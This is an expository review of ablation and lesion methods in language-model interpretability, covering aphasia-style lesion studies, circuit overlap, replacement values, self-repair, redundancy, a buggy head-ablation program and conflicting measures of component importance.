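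The researchers used two related models. OLMo has ordinary MLP layers, and OLMoE replaces each of these with 64 experts, 8 of which process each token. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts from people with Wernicke's. During this training, they recorded which experts (or neurons, in OLMo) contributed most, by multiplying each weight by its gradient. Then, in the original models, they overwrote up to 2% of these units with random weights.

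The damage was measured with the text-based items of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored from 0 to 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, and larger lesions produced lower scores. Lesions to the selected units did more harm than lesions to the same number of random units. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with the Broca lesion replied only "Yes", and OLMo with the Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model."

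These results show that the selected units matter more than random ones, but the total score measures how severe a deficit is, not what type it is. In OLMoE the Wernicke lesion lowered the total faster than the Broca lesion, and in OLMo the two ended at similar levels. Neither result shows a dissociation, because the total is only one score. The battery also has separate parts for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. To support the claim about types, scores on these parts would need to show that the Broca lesion harms speech more than the Wernicke lesion does, and that the Wernicke lesion harms comprehension more.

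The random lesions are also a weak control, because units that contribute most to learning one kind of text probably matter for most text. A better control would be to fine-tune a third copy on transcripts from people without aphasia and damage the units that contributed most to learning those. Since one of the intact models scored only 0.17 points above the threshold, almost any damage would lower its score into the range for aphasia.

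Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the two types of aphasic speech. It assigned 80% to 95% of the fine-tuned models' outputs to the intended type. This shows that the models learned to imitate the transcripts, but it doesn't show that lesioning a model produces the same types of speech. Running the classifier on the lesioned models' outputs would test that more directly.

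Roll and colleagues compared their lesioned models' outputs with 6,000 language samples from people with five types of aphasia and a control group. Both were scored for the symptoms that apply to people and models alike. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the model outputs, and difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the model outputs. Repetition was more common in the models, appearing in 43.4% of their outputs and 10.9% of the human samples. In a smaller set scored by experts, 50 of 306 human samples and none of 255 model outputs fitted the template for a classical syndrome.

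When the researchers compared lesions to seven weight matrices with six groups of people, one of the 42 similarities remained significant after correction. Lesions to the key matrix resembled anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean profiles of the same shape). But the same lesions had a similarity of 0.70 to the people without aphasia. Roll and colleagues conclude that such matches hide large differences, and that aphasia syndromes depend on how the human brain works and would not result from just any disruption of language.

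This is good evidence against interpreting the effects of ordinary lesions as clinical types. It doesn't directly refute Wang and colleagues, because Roll and colleagues damaged whole matrices in other models rather than the units chosen through fine-tuning. Some of the difference may come from comparing transcribed speech with typed text, since speech contains more hesitations. The obvious next experiment is to score the outputs of Wang and colleagues' lesioned models for individual symptoms.

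### Shared parts or shared performance?

We can also find the components a model needs for each test and compare them across tests, instead of damaging one component and giving many tests. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) did this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Formal ability means getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of a made-up word. Functional ability means using language to do something, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box holds an apple. Many neuroscientists think the human brain has one network for all formal abilities, separate from the areas that support functional ones.

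For five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for each of five formal and five functional tasks, along with a reversed version of the capital-city task. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a contrasting prompt. They compared the circuits in two ways:

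overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

cross-task performance = (score of task 1's circuit on task 2 − fully corrupted score) / (intact score − fully corrupted score)

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. A cross-task performance of 1 means that the circuit for one task performs the other task as well as the whole model does.

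| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Two formal circuits share hardly more connections than a formal and a functional one, so overlap gives little sign of a common formal network. Cross-task performance does separate the two kinds of task. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons, but again only in performance.

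The measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might have low overlap but share a few crucial connections, so that each can partly do the other's task. Or they might share many connections that every task needs, such as those involving the MLP layers, all of which appeared in every circuit. Differences in size also limit overlap. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections and the one for naming the colour of an object contained 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

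Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task performance a valid measure of whether two tasks use the same mechanism, because important connections affect it more. That seems right if the question is whether the shared parts matter. But one formal circuit typically recovers only about a ninth (0.11) of the performance on another formal task, which is still low. The models seem to share some important machinery across formal tasks, but not to have a single network that does them all.

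Hanna and colleagues also explain how general damage can look like the loss of a language network. A 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations differed most between real sentences and lists of non-words, set them to zero and found that the model performed worse. But a few neurons in each layer can have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest. These neurons often show the largest differences between any two kinds of input, and disturbing them severely impairs nearly everything the model does. Random neurons are a poor control for this, so we would need to ablate other neurons with equally large activations and include tests that don't require language.

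### Test names and the skills behind them

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) use a battery in the other direction in *Benchmark Profiling*, to find out which abilities existing tests depend on. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For each ability, they ranked the model's MLP weights by their estimated importance for answering these questions and set the top 1.024% to zero. They then gave the altered models ten standard tests and calculated

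ability impact score = (intact score − altered score) / (intact score − chance score)

A score of 0 means the ablation made no difference, and a score of 1 means it reduced the model to guessing. A negative score means performance improved.

The profiles often differed from what a test's name suggests. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on temporal reasoning and common sense, and only modestly on deduction. GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, depended most on long-term knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage relate. If the profiles are right, a component whose ablation lowers the GSM8K score may play no part in arithmetic.

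But the same doubt applies to the names of the ablated abilities. Ten experts chose the intended ability for 92.2% of a sample of the questions, which validates the questions but not the weights. The accuracies that Kim and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct allow us to work out some of the scores:

| Ablated ability | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Factual questions (NQ-Open) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.04 | 0.24 |
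| Contextual recall | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning harmed performance on factual questions six times as much, in relative terms, as performance on maths problems. Removing those for contextual recall (remembering details from a passage) did slightly more harm on both tests. The results show no crossed pattern, so they fit a simpler explanation in which both ablations cause general damage, the second causes a little more, and performance on factual questions is more easily damaged. Ablating the same number of random MLP weights, or weights that rank highly for all ten abilities, would help to test this.

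General damage was even clearer when the researchers chose weights from the whole model instead of only the MLP layers. The impact scores on GSM8K rose to 0.88 for quantitative reasoning and 0.87 for contextual recall, and the model wrote repetitive, incoherent text. They therefore restricted the main experiment to MLP weights.

Some of the scores were negative. For instance, removing the weights for long-term knowledge raised accuracy on LogiQA by 1 or 2 points. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that irrelevant abilities can interfere with a task. This is plausible, but ten abilities and ten tests give 100 scores for each model, and a few small gains among them could easily be due to chance. Repeating the ablations with a new set of diagnostic questions would show whether the same scores are negative again.

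### The Donkey Kong transistor

The best-known warning about this kind of inference is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Jonas and Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions.

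The researchers disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Some were necessary for Donkey Kong alone, so the usual reasoning would classify them as Donkey Kong transistors.

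No transistor is specific to one game. Each is part of a simple circuit, for example one that adds two binary digits, and the games use these circuits in different ways. The lesion results were correct, and different transistors could even show a double dissociation between two games, but it would be a mistake to describe a transistor's function using the names of the tests. None of the tests was about addition, so no profile of results could have identified an adder.

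An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, is a little more favourable to lesion studies. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer, selects those with display problems and finds that all of them have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, though she still doesn't know how it works. Unlike a transistor, a video card has one job that users can see. Jonas and Kording similarly accept that disabling a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it.

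Replies to the study questioned the comparison with the brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like a processor's. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) notes that the large brain-research projects whose methods the study borrowed assume that the brain works like a supercomputer. The doubt about modules also applies to neural networks, since their internal organisation comes from training rather than part-by-part design. But this hardly makes it safer to name a component after a test, because if a network has no clean modules, we have even less reason to expect its components to match the tests we happen to choose.

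Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions could have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip perform one operation at every step. This is very difficult with a brain but often possible with a language model. Suppose our battery consists of translation, summarising and question answering, and ablating the head that tags "book" as a noun or a verb harms translation most. We might then call it a translation head. Adding the contrast prompts for "book" to the battery could reveal what the head does.

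As with BERT after the erasure of word class, the kind of error can reveal more than the score. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of features that were active together when Gemma 2 2B answered questions about countries. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With one group ablated, its top answers were "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome", so it still produced capitals but had lost the country. With another group ablated, its top answers were "the" and "China", so it had kept the country but largely lost the request for a capital. A test that recorded only whether answers were right or wrong would not have distinguished the two ablations.

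Deng and colleagues chose these groups partly because ablating them produced such errors, so the errors are not independent evidence. They therefore tested the groups on questions with different wording. When they suppressed the group for one country and amplified the group for another, the model gave the second country's capital, currency or language in 96% of cases. Doing the same with the groups for the type of fact, for example replacing "capital" with "language", worked in 93%.

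## How much of a measured effect comes from the intervention itself?

When an ablated Gemma named "Madrid" as the capital of China, the answer showed what the ablation had removed. A function without an output rarely gives such a clear sign. Flip rates, KL divergence, probe readings and symptom profiles all compare an intact model with an altered one, so any fault in the alteration affects the score. Suppose we ablate a head that may tag word class and get a KL of 0.3 nats. We could get the same value because the model lost the tag, because the replacement value disrupted later layers, because another head made up for most of the loss, or because a bug altered the wrong head.

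### What goes in when a component comes out

A component's activation on an input is its average plus a variation specific to that input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input and later layers depend on that vector, zero ablation can do great damage even though the head's output carries almost no information about the input.

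The average can also be a value the component never outputs. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the square of this output. The square is always 1, so it gives the network no information about the input. Mean ablation and zero ablation both set the component to 0, which changes the square to 0 on every input. Resample ablation leaves the square at 1 because it always inserts +1 or −1.

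Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

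a* = the constant a that minimises the average, over inputs x, of L(output on x with the component set to a, original output on x)

L is a loss such as KL divergence, so the method also works for a function without an output. In the square example, a* is +1 or −1 and the damage is zero.

Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is set to a, and let a* be the value that minimizes g. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g at the mean, and resample ablation gives an average of g over many values. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can have an average loss below g(a*). Any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing, since the constant a* carries no information about the input either. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

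They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The last column of this table shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with patching from the same sentence with different names:

| Replacement value | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with patching from a similar sentence |
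|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from how patching ranked them.

The replacement can also make it harder to tell where an effect comes from. Li and Janson removed the subject from factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. When they removed the subject with random noise, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability. With an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered less with the constant than with noise, averaging 1.7% compared with 7.0%.

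Optimal ablation can miss what a component does, because the constant is fitted to a particular set of inputs. If "book" is a verb in every sentence, the best constant can encode "verb", and a head that tags word class will seem to do nothing, so the set has to include both nouns and verbs. A component that does the same thing on every possible input will score zero whatever set we use, and zero ablation may be the better test for it.

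### How much of the signal did the ablation remove?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that account for just over half of the effect on the verdict. For a matched pair of statements, let m be the midpoint between a neuron's two activations. The dose of a replacement value v is

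dose = 2 × (m − v) / (activation on the other statement − activation on this one)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2. This inserts a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as normal, rather than just removing the signal for "true". If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. With either method, the dose varies from pair to pair and can be very large when the pair's two activations are close.

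This calculation requires a matched pair, such as "book" as a noun and as a verb. With one, we can check whether the replacement value lies between the two natural activations before interpreting the damage.

### Content or location?

Some places in a network may be fragile to any change of a given size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. Mean ablation changes a block's output by a certain vector. Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of that vector and applied the result at the same place. The shuffled change is exactly as large as the original but has nothing to do with what the block computed. They then calculated

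content effect = accuracy after the shuffled change − accuracy after the real ablation

Ablating one block of the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points on 50,000 images. The average content effect was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. The drop in accuracy is therefore very weak evidence about what the blocks compute.

The test can detect an effect of content when there is one. In two other classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, the real ablation was worse than the shuffled one by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. Ablating blocks in those models also does more damage, which leaves more room for a difference. Relative to the damage, content mattered about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T when measured by accuracy, and far less than in DeiT-Small.

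We could use the same control for the number units in an object classifier, without needing a theory of what the units do. If a shuffled change flips as many labels as the ablation does, the flips are not evidence about number.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often patch a single direction within a component instead of the whole component. Each activation has a projection on the direction, which is a number saying how far the activation extends along it. The patch replaces one projection with another:

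patched activation = original activation + (projection on the source input − original projection) × direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and output weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant (always 0), so the output comes entirely from the third.

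Suppose we run the network on 3 and patch from a run on 5:

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Second unit | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Third unit | 3, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | 4, 1, 3 | 5 |
| First and second units together | 5, 0, 3 | 3 |

The two runs differ along the halfway direction only because the disconnected unit differs, and the patch moves part of that difference into the dormant unit. The output changes to 5, as if we had patched the third unit, even though that unit still holds 3. Patching the disconnected and dormant units in full has no effect on the output, because the dormant unit is 0 in both runs.

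Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which of two names came first. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP slightly increased the difference. For a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, the three corresponding patches gave similar reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A reduction above 100% means that the other name has the higher logit on average.

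Such directions are probably common in MLPs. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output. The search found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones.

Ahmad and colleagues note a dispute over whether this is really an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the hidden layer, the halfway direction can serve as the genuine one. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Even if we reject the word "illusion", a patch that works on one direction but not on the whole MLP is poor evidence that the MLP normally supplies the information.

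The risk that a measured effect comes from the intervention itself is greater for hidden functions because we often choose the direction ourselves. If we search for a direction that changes the model's prediction after "book" from "a" to a full stop, finding one does not show that the model stores word class there.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can also make an important component appear to have no effect, because later layers can compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top token.

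For ablations in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer that directly contributes 2 logits may therefore lower the final logit by only 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

Sometimes a later attention layer compensated by contributing more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also compensated by lowering it less, and at layer 23 this accounted for almost the entire response. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the compensation, but this model was trained without it.

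The MLPs' response is not necessarily a repair. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 to a logit, and a later one always subtracts half of whatever the early one adds, for a net contribution of 2. If we ablate the early neuron, both contributions disappear. The logit falls by 2 instead of 4, and the later neuron seems to have compensated for the other 2, although it only stopped subtracting.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the dose to the neurons behind the true-or-false verdict. They fitted the contribution of each later neuron or direction with a straight line:

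contribution = constant + slope × dose

Of 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, so those candidates counteract the signal even in the intact model. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should produce a bend. The evidence comes from one task and one token position, so other cases of self-repair may work differently.

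The distinction affects how we read a small score. With a standing opponent, the fall of 2 correctly measures what the output loses but understates what the early neuron writes. The score can even be zero when there is a true backup, although the component produces the whole effect in the intact model.

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation only in the logit of the top token and leave open whether models also restore missing internal features. Comparing a probe placed soon after the ablated component with one placed later could help show whether they do.

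### Either of two parts will do

Redundancy can hide a function even when nothing reacts to the ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a formula for an either-or circuit:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Let x and y be the outputs of two heads that both detect that "book" is a verb:

| First head | Second head | Output |
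|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 |

Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so both score zero, but ablating both destroys the function. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that a search will drop the first head it tries and keep the second if it removes components one by one and discards any that seem unnecessary. If we instead start with both heads ablated and restore one, the output returns to 1 whichever head we choose, so we find both. Restoring one part at a time fails when a circuit needs both, as in the "Nobel Peace" example, so we need to test by ablating and by restoring.

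*Start Making Sense(s)* found redundancy of this kind in a function for which the model has no output. Two heads in a 14-million-parameter model help encode the intended meaning of ambiguous words. Early in training, ablating both heads damaged their layer's activations much more than ablating either one. By the end, ablating one particular head did nearly as much damage as ablating both, so the redundancy had largely disappeared.

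Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 144 single ablations, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and each must be run on the full set of inputs. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets in total. Most combinations would also reveal nothing. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) tested all pairs of neurons in a simulation of a worm's nervous system. It found 33,410 pairs in which neither neuron mattered alone, and removing both neurons had an effect in only 57 of them.

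It is much cheaper to remove a known set of components first and then test the others one at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each remaining component by

growth = size of its effect with the known set removed − size of its effect with the known set present

In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the correct name to the output in the John and Mary sentences. Removing these three heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads took over. Earlier research had identified eight of these backup heads. Removing all eleven heads together had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each one alone.

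With the three heads as the known set, 141 candidates remain. Each candidate needs two runs, and the whole experiment needs two reference runs, for a total of 284. The growth score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed on the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so finding the backups depended on which heads they removed. The score did much worse on other mechanisms, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was 0.123.

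No score based on single ablations could have found a completely dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can look identical to an irrelevant one until something else fails. Their score, like KL divergence, needs no labels, but it needs an initial set of components to remove. For word class, a downstream probe could supply that set.

Joint ablation can cause extra damage even when the components are not redundant, because two large changes can do more than twice the harm of one. When Kousar and Zia removed all of MambaVision's blocks of one type at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single effects. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, which suggests that those blocks do share something. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffled changes also caused most of the extra damage, provided that the two changes kept their original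 alignment with each other.

### Ablating the wrong thing

The code may also alter something other than the intended component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes how Juli Huang found this error while checking an existing program for ablating attention heads. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The program zeroed a block of 64 numbers *after* the multiplication, when every number was already a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs.

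Suppose two heads output 2 and 5, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, 7 and −3. Ablating the first head correctly means zeroing its output before the matrix, which gives 5 and −5. Zeroing the first number after the matrix gives 0 and −3, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. The effects the methods assigned to the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again had no heads in common.

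The faulty program still produced a ranking, and a researcher studying a hidden function would have had no reason to doubt it. Direct checks on the code can catch the error by confirming that the intervention changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers before the matrix, and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off. Running the same code on a behaviour whose important heads are already known also helps.

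Huang then used the correct method to look for heads that matter for copying, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer because accuracy was a poor measure of an ablation's effect. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. It got none of the questions right on an arithmetic task that served as a control, so its accuracy there could not fall. The log-probability averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, and could rise or fall on both tasks.

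Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them. On the test half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. The average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, respectively, and none of the 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen heads.

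This shows that the five heads matter for copying, but they may matter for every task. To test this, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The additional data weakened the evidence that the heads are specific to copying, though they still affected copying more than random heads did. In DistilGPT2, however, the chosen heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

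Arithmetic was also an awkward comparison because the model typically gives the right sum a probability of about 0.0006. An ablation that changes this number may not affect any arithmetic the model actually does. A task the model performs well without copying would have been a better control.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar gap between importance and specificity in larger models. For most of its six tasks, removing the heads and MLPs identified for the task did more damage than removing the same number and type of components at random. But removing the components identified for other tasks did nearly as much damage. The difference averaged 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers identified the components. Single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

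### The minimum controls

Huang's results show why random components are the first control to add. They should match the chosen ones in number, type and layer, and must not include any of them. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B sets do at least as well as the chosen components, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 sets and 0.001 with 1,000. For a claim about a hidden function, we should apply the same comparison to both specificity and the raw effect.

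A well-matched control set isn't always available. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied a group of heads involved in continuing repeated sequences. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Ablating it destroyed 97.1% of the ability. Ablating a random set of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%, but those heads came from different layers. Ablating a set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but 222 of its heads belonged to the original group. We can't tell from either comparison how much of the damage depends on which layers the ablated heads are in.

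Testing the chosen components on held-out inputs guards against mistaking lucky scores for real effects. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any effect, and our measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The five highest scores will still average about 0.22 nats. On new inputs, the same five heads will average about zero. If we test the random sets on the inputs we used to choose the heads, they can't correct for this, because we didn't select them for high scores.

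Repeating the experiment with a second replacement value shows which results depend on the first. *Beyond Importance* (2026) did this for factual recall in GPT-2 small. The MLP in the first layer ranked first with both zero and mean ablation, but one of the study's other measures changed in size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the 0.412 nats may come from spoofing. If a ranking stays the same but the sizes change, we can report the ranking but should be cautious about the sizes.

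The measure should also be graded and have room to rise or fall. Log-probability suits a constructed output, and if there isn't one, we can use KL divergence or a probe's margin. If the score is still close to zero, we should ablate the component together with its likely backups before calling it unimportant.

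## When the measures disagree, which should be believed?

KL divergence, flips, probes and test scores measure different things, so they can rank the same components differently even when every experiment is sound and carefully controlled.

### The same components in a different order

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model with two kinds of layer. Six of its 24 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, a cheaper variant for long texts. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed all the layers of one kind, and separately the same number of random layers. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a higher value means worse predictions:

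| Layers removed | Mean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 7.6 |
| All 18 linear layers | 20.2% | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers | 19.9% | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 attention layers | 21.0% | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 20.6% | 41,154 |

Removing the linear layers did over 400 times as much damage as removing the attention layers when measured by perplexity, but the two kinds of layer seem equally important when measured by accuracy. Accuracy can't separate them because removing either kind reduced it to about the level of guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the model scored 25.0% without the linear layers and 21.4% without the attention layers.

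Perplexity had room to rise, but its averages can mislead too. The average after removing six random layers comes almost entirely from one of five draws, which included the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged about 350. Removing the attention layers therefore looks 66 times less harmful than removing random ones on average, even though it did more harm than most of the random draws.

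Borobia and colleagues also removed components from single layers and compared the drop in accuracy with a KL score. The correlation was −0.07 in Qwen and −0.005 in a second model, Falcon-H1-0.5B. This is weaker evidence against KL than it seems, because they computed the KL score with a logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into token probabilities and so skips whatever later layers do. They also computed it on only 512 tokens of Wikipedia text, but measured accuracy on exam questions. The choice of text can't be the whole explanation, because the size of the change a layer makes to the residual stream, measured on the same text, predicted the drop somewhat better (0.55 and 0.27).

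Another measure takes less compute because it needs no ablation. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, so a layer that hardly changes the direction of its input gets a score near zero. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with the change in accuracy after removing each layer, using three models and ten datasets. A good measure would have a correlation close to −1, but the correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a low score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%.

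Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be total by constructing a transformer in which removing the lowest-scoring layer takes accuracy from perfect to zero, because later layers amplify the tiny change it makes. They also report that the score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. The correlations are better evidence than this figure, which sounds worse than it is because the standard is strict and many of the errors were small. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time by the same standard.

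One pruning study concludes that researchers should measure accuracy directly. When the researchers removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B, choosing layers separately for each of eight benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.5% if they chose by accuracy, 59.5% by cosine similarity and 57.4% by the divergence between output distributions. This is evidence against using output divergence to guide pruning, but the comparison is biased towards accuracy because they chose the layers using each benchmark's own training questions. When they chose layers by accuracy on general web text, the benchmark average was only 50.2%. Accuracy is a good measure of importance for a known task, but a function with no output has no such task on which to measure it.

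Gradients are another shortcut, because a computer can calculate them for all components together. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a weight changed slightly. In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to reverse lists of numbers and ten to sort them. Ye ranked each network's 20 components twice, once by gradient size and once by the accuracy lost under mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 for reversing and 0.32 for sorting, and in one sorting network it was −0.11.

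In that network, removing two components with low gradients cut accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing two with high gradients raised it to 68.5%. Ye chose these components partly by their ablation scores, so the direction of the contrast was expected, but its size shows how misleading gradients can be. The two measures can disagree whenever the response is nonlinear, because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change, while ablation removes everything that varies with the input.

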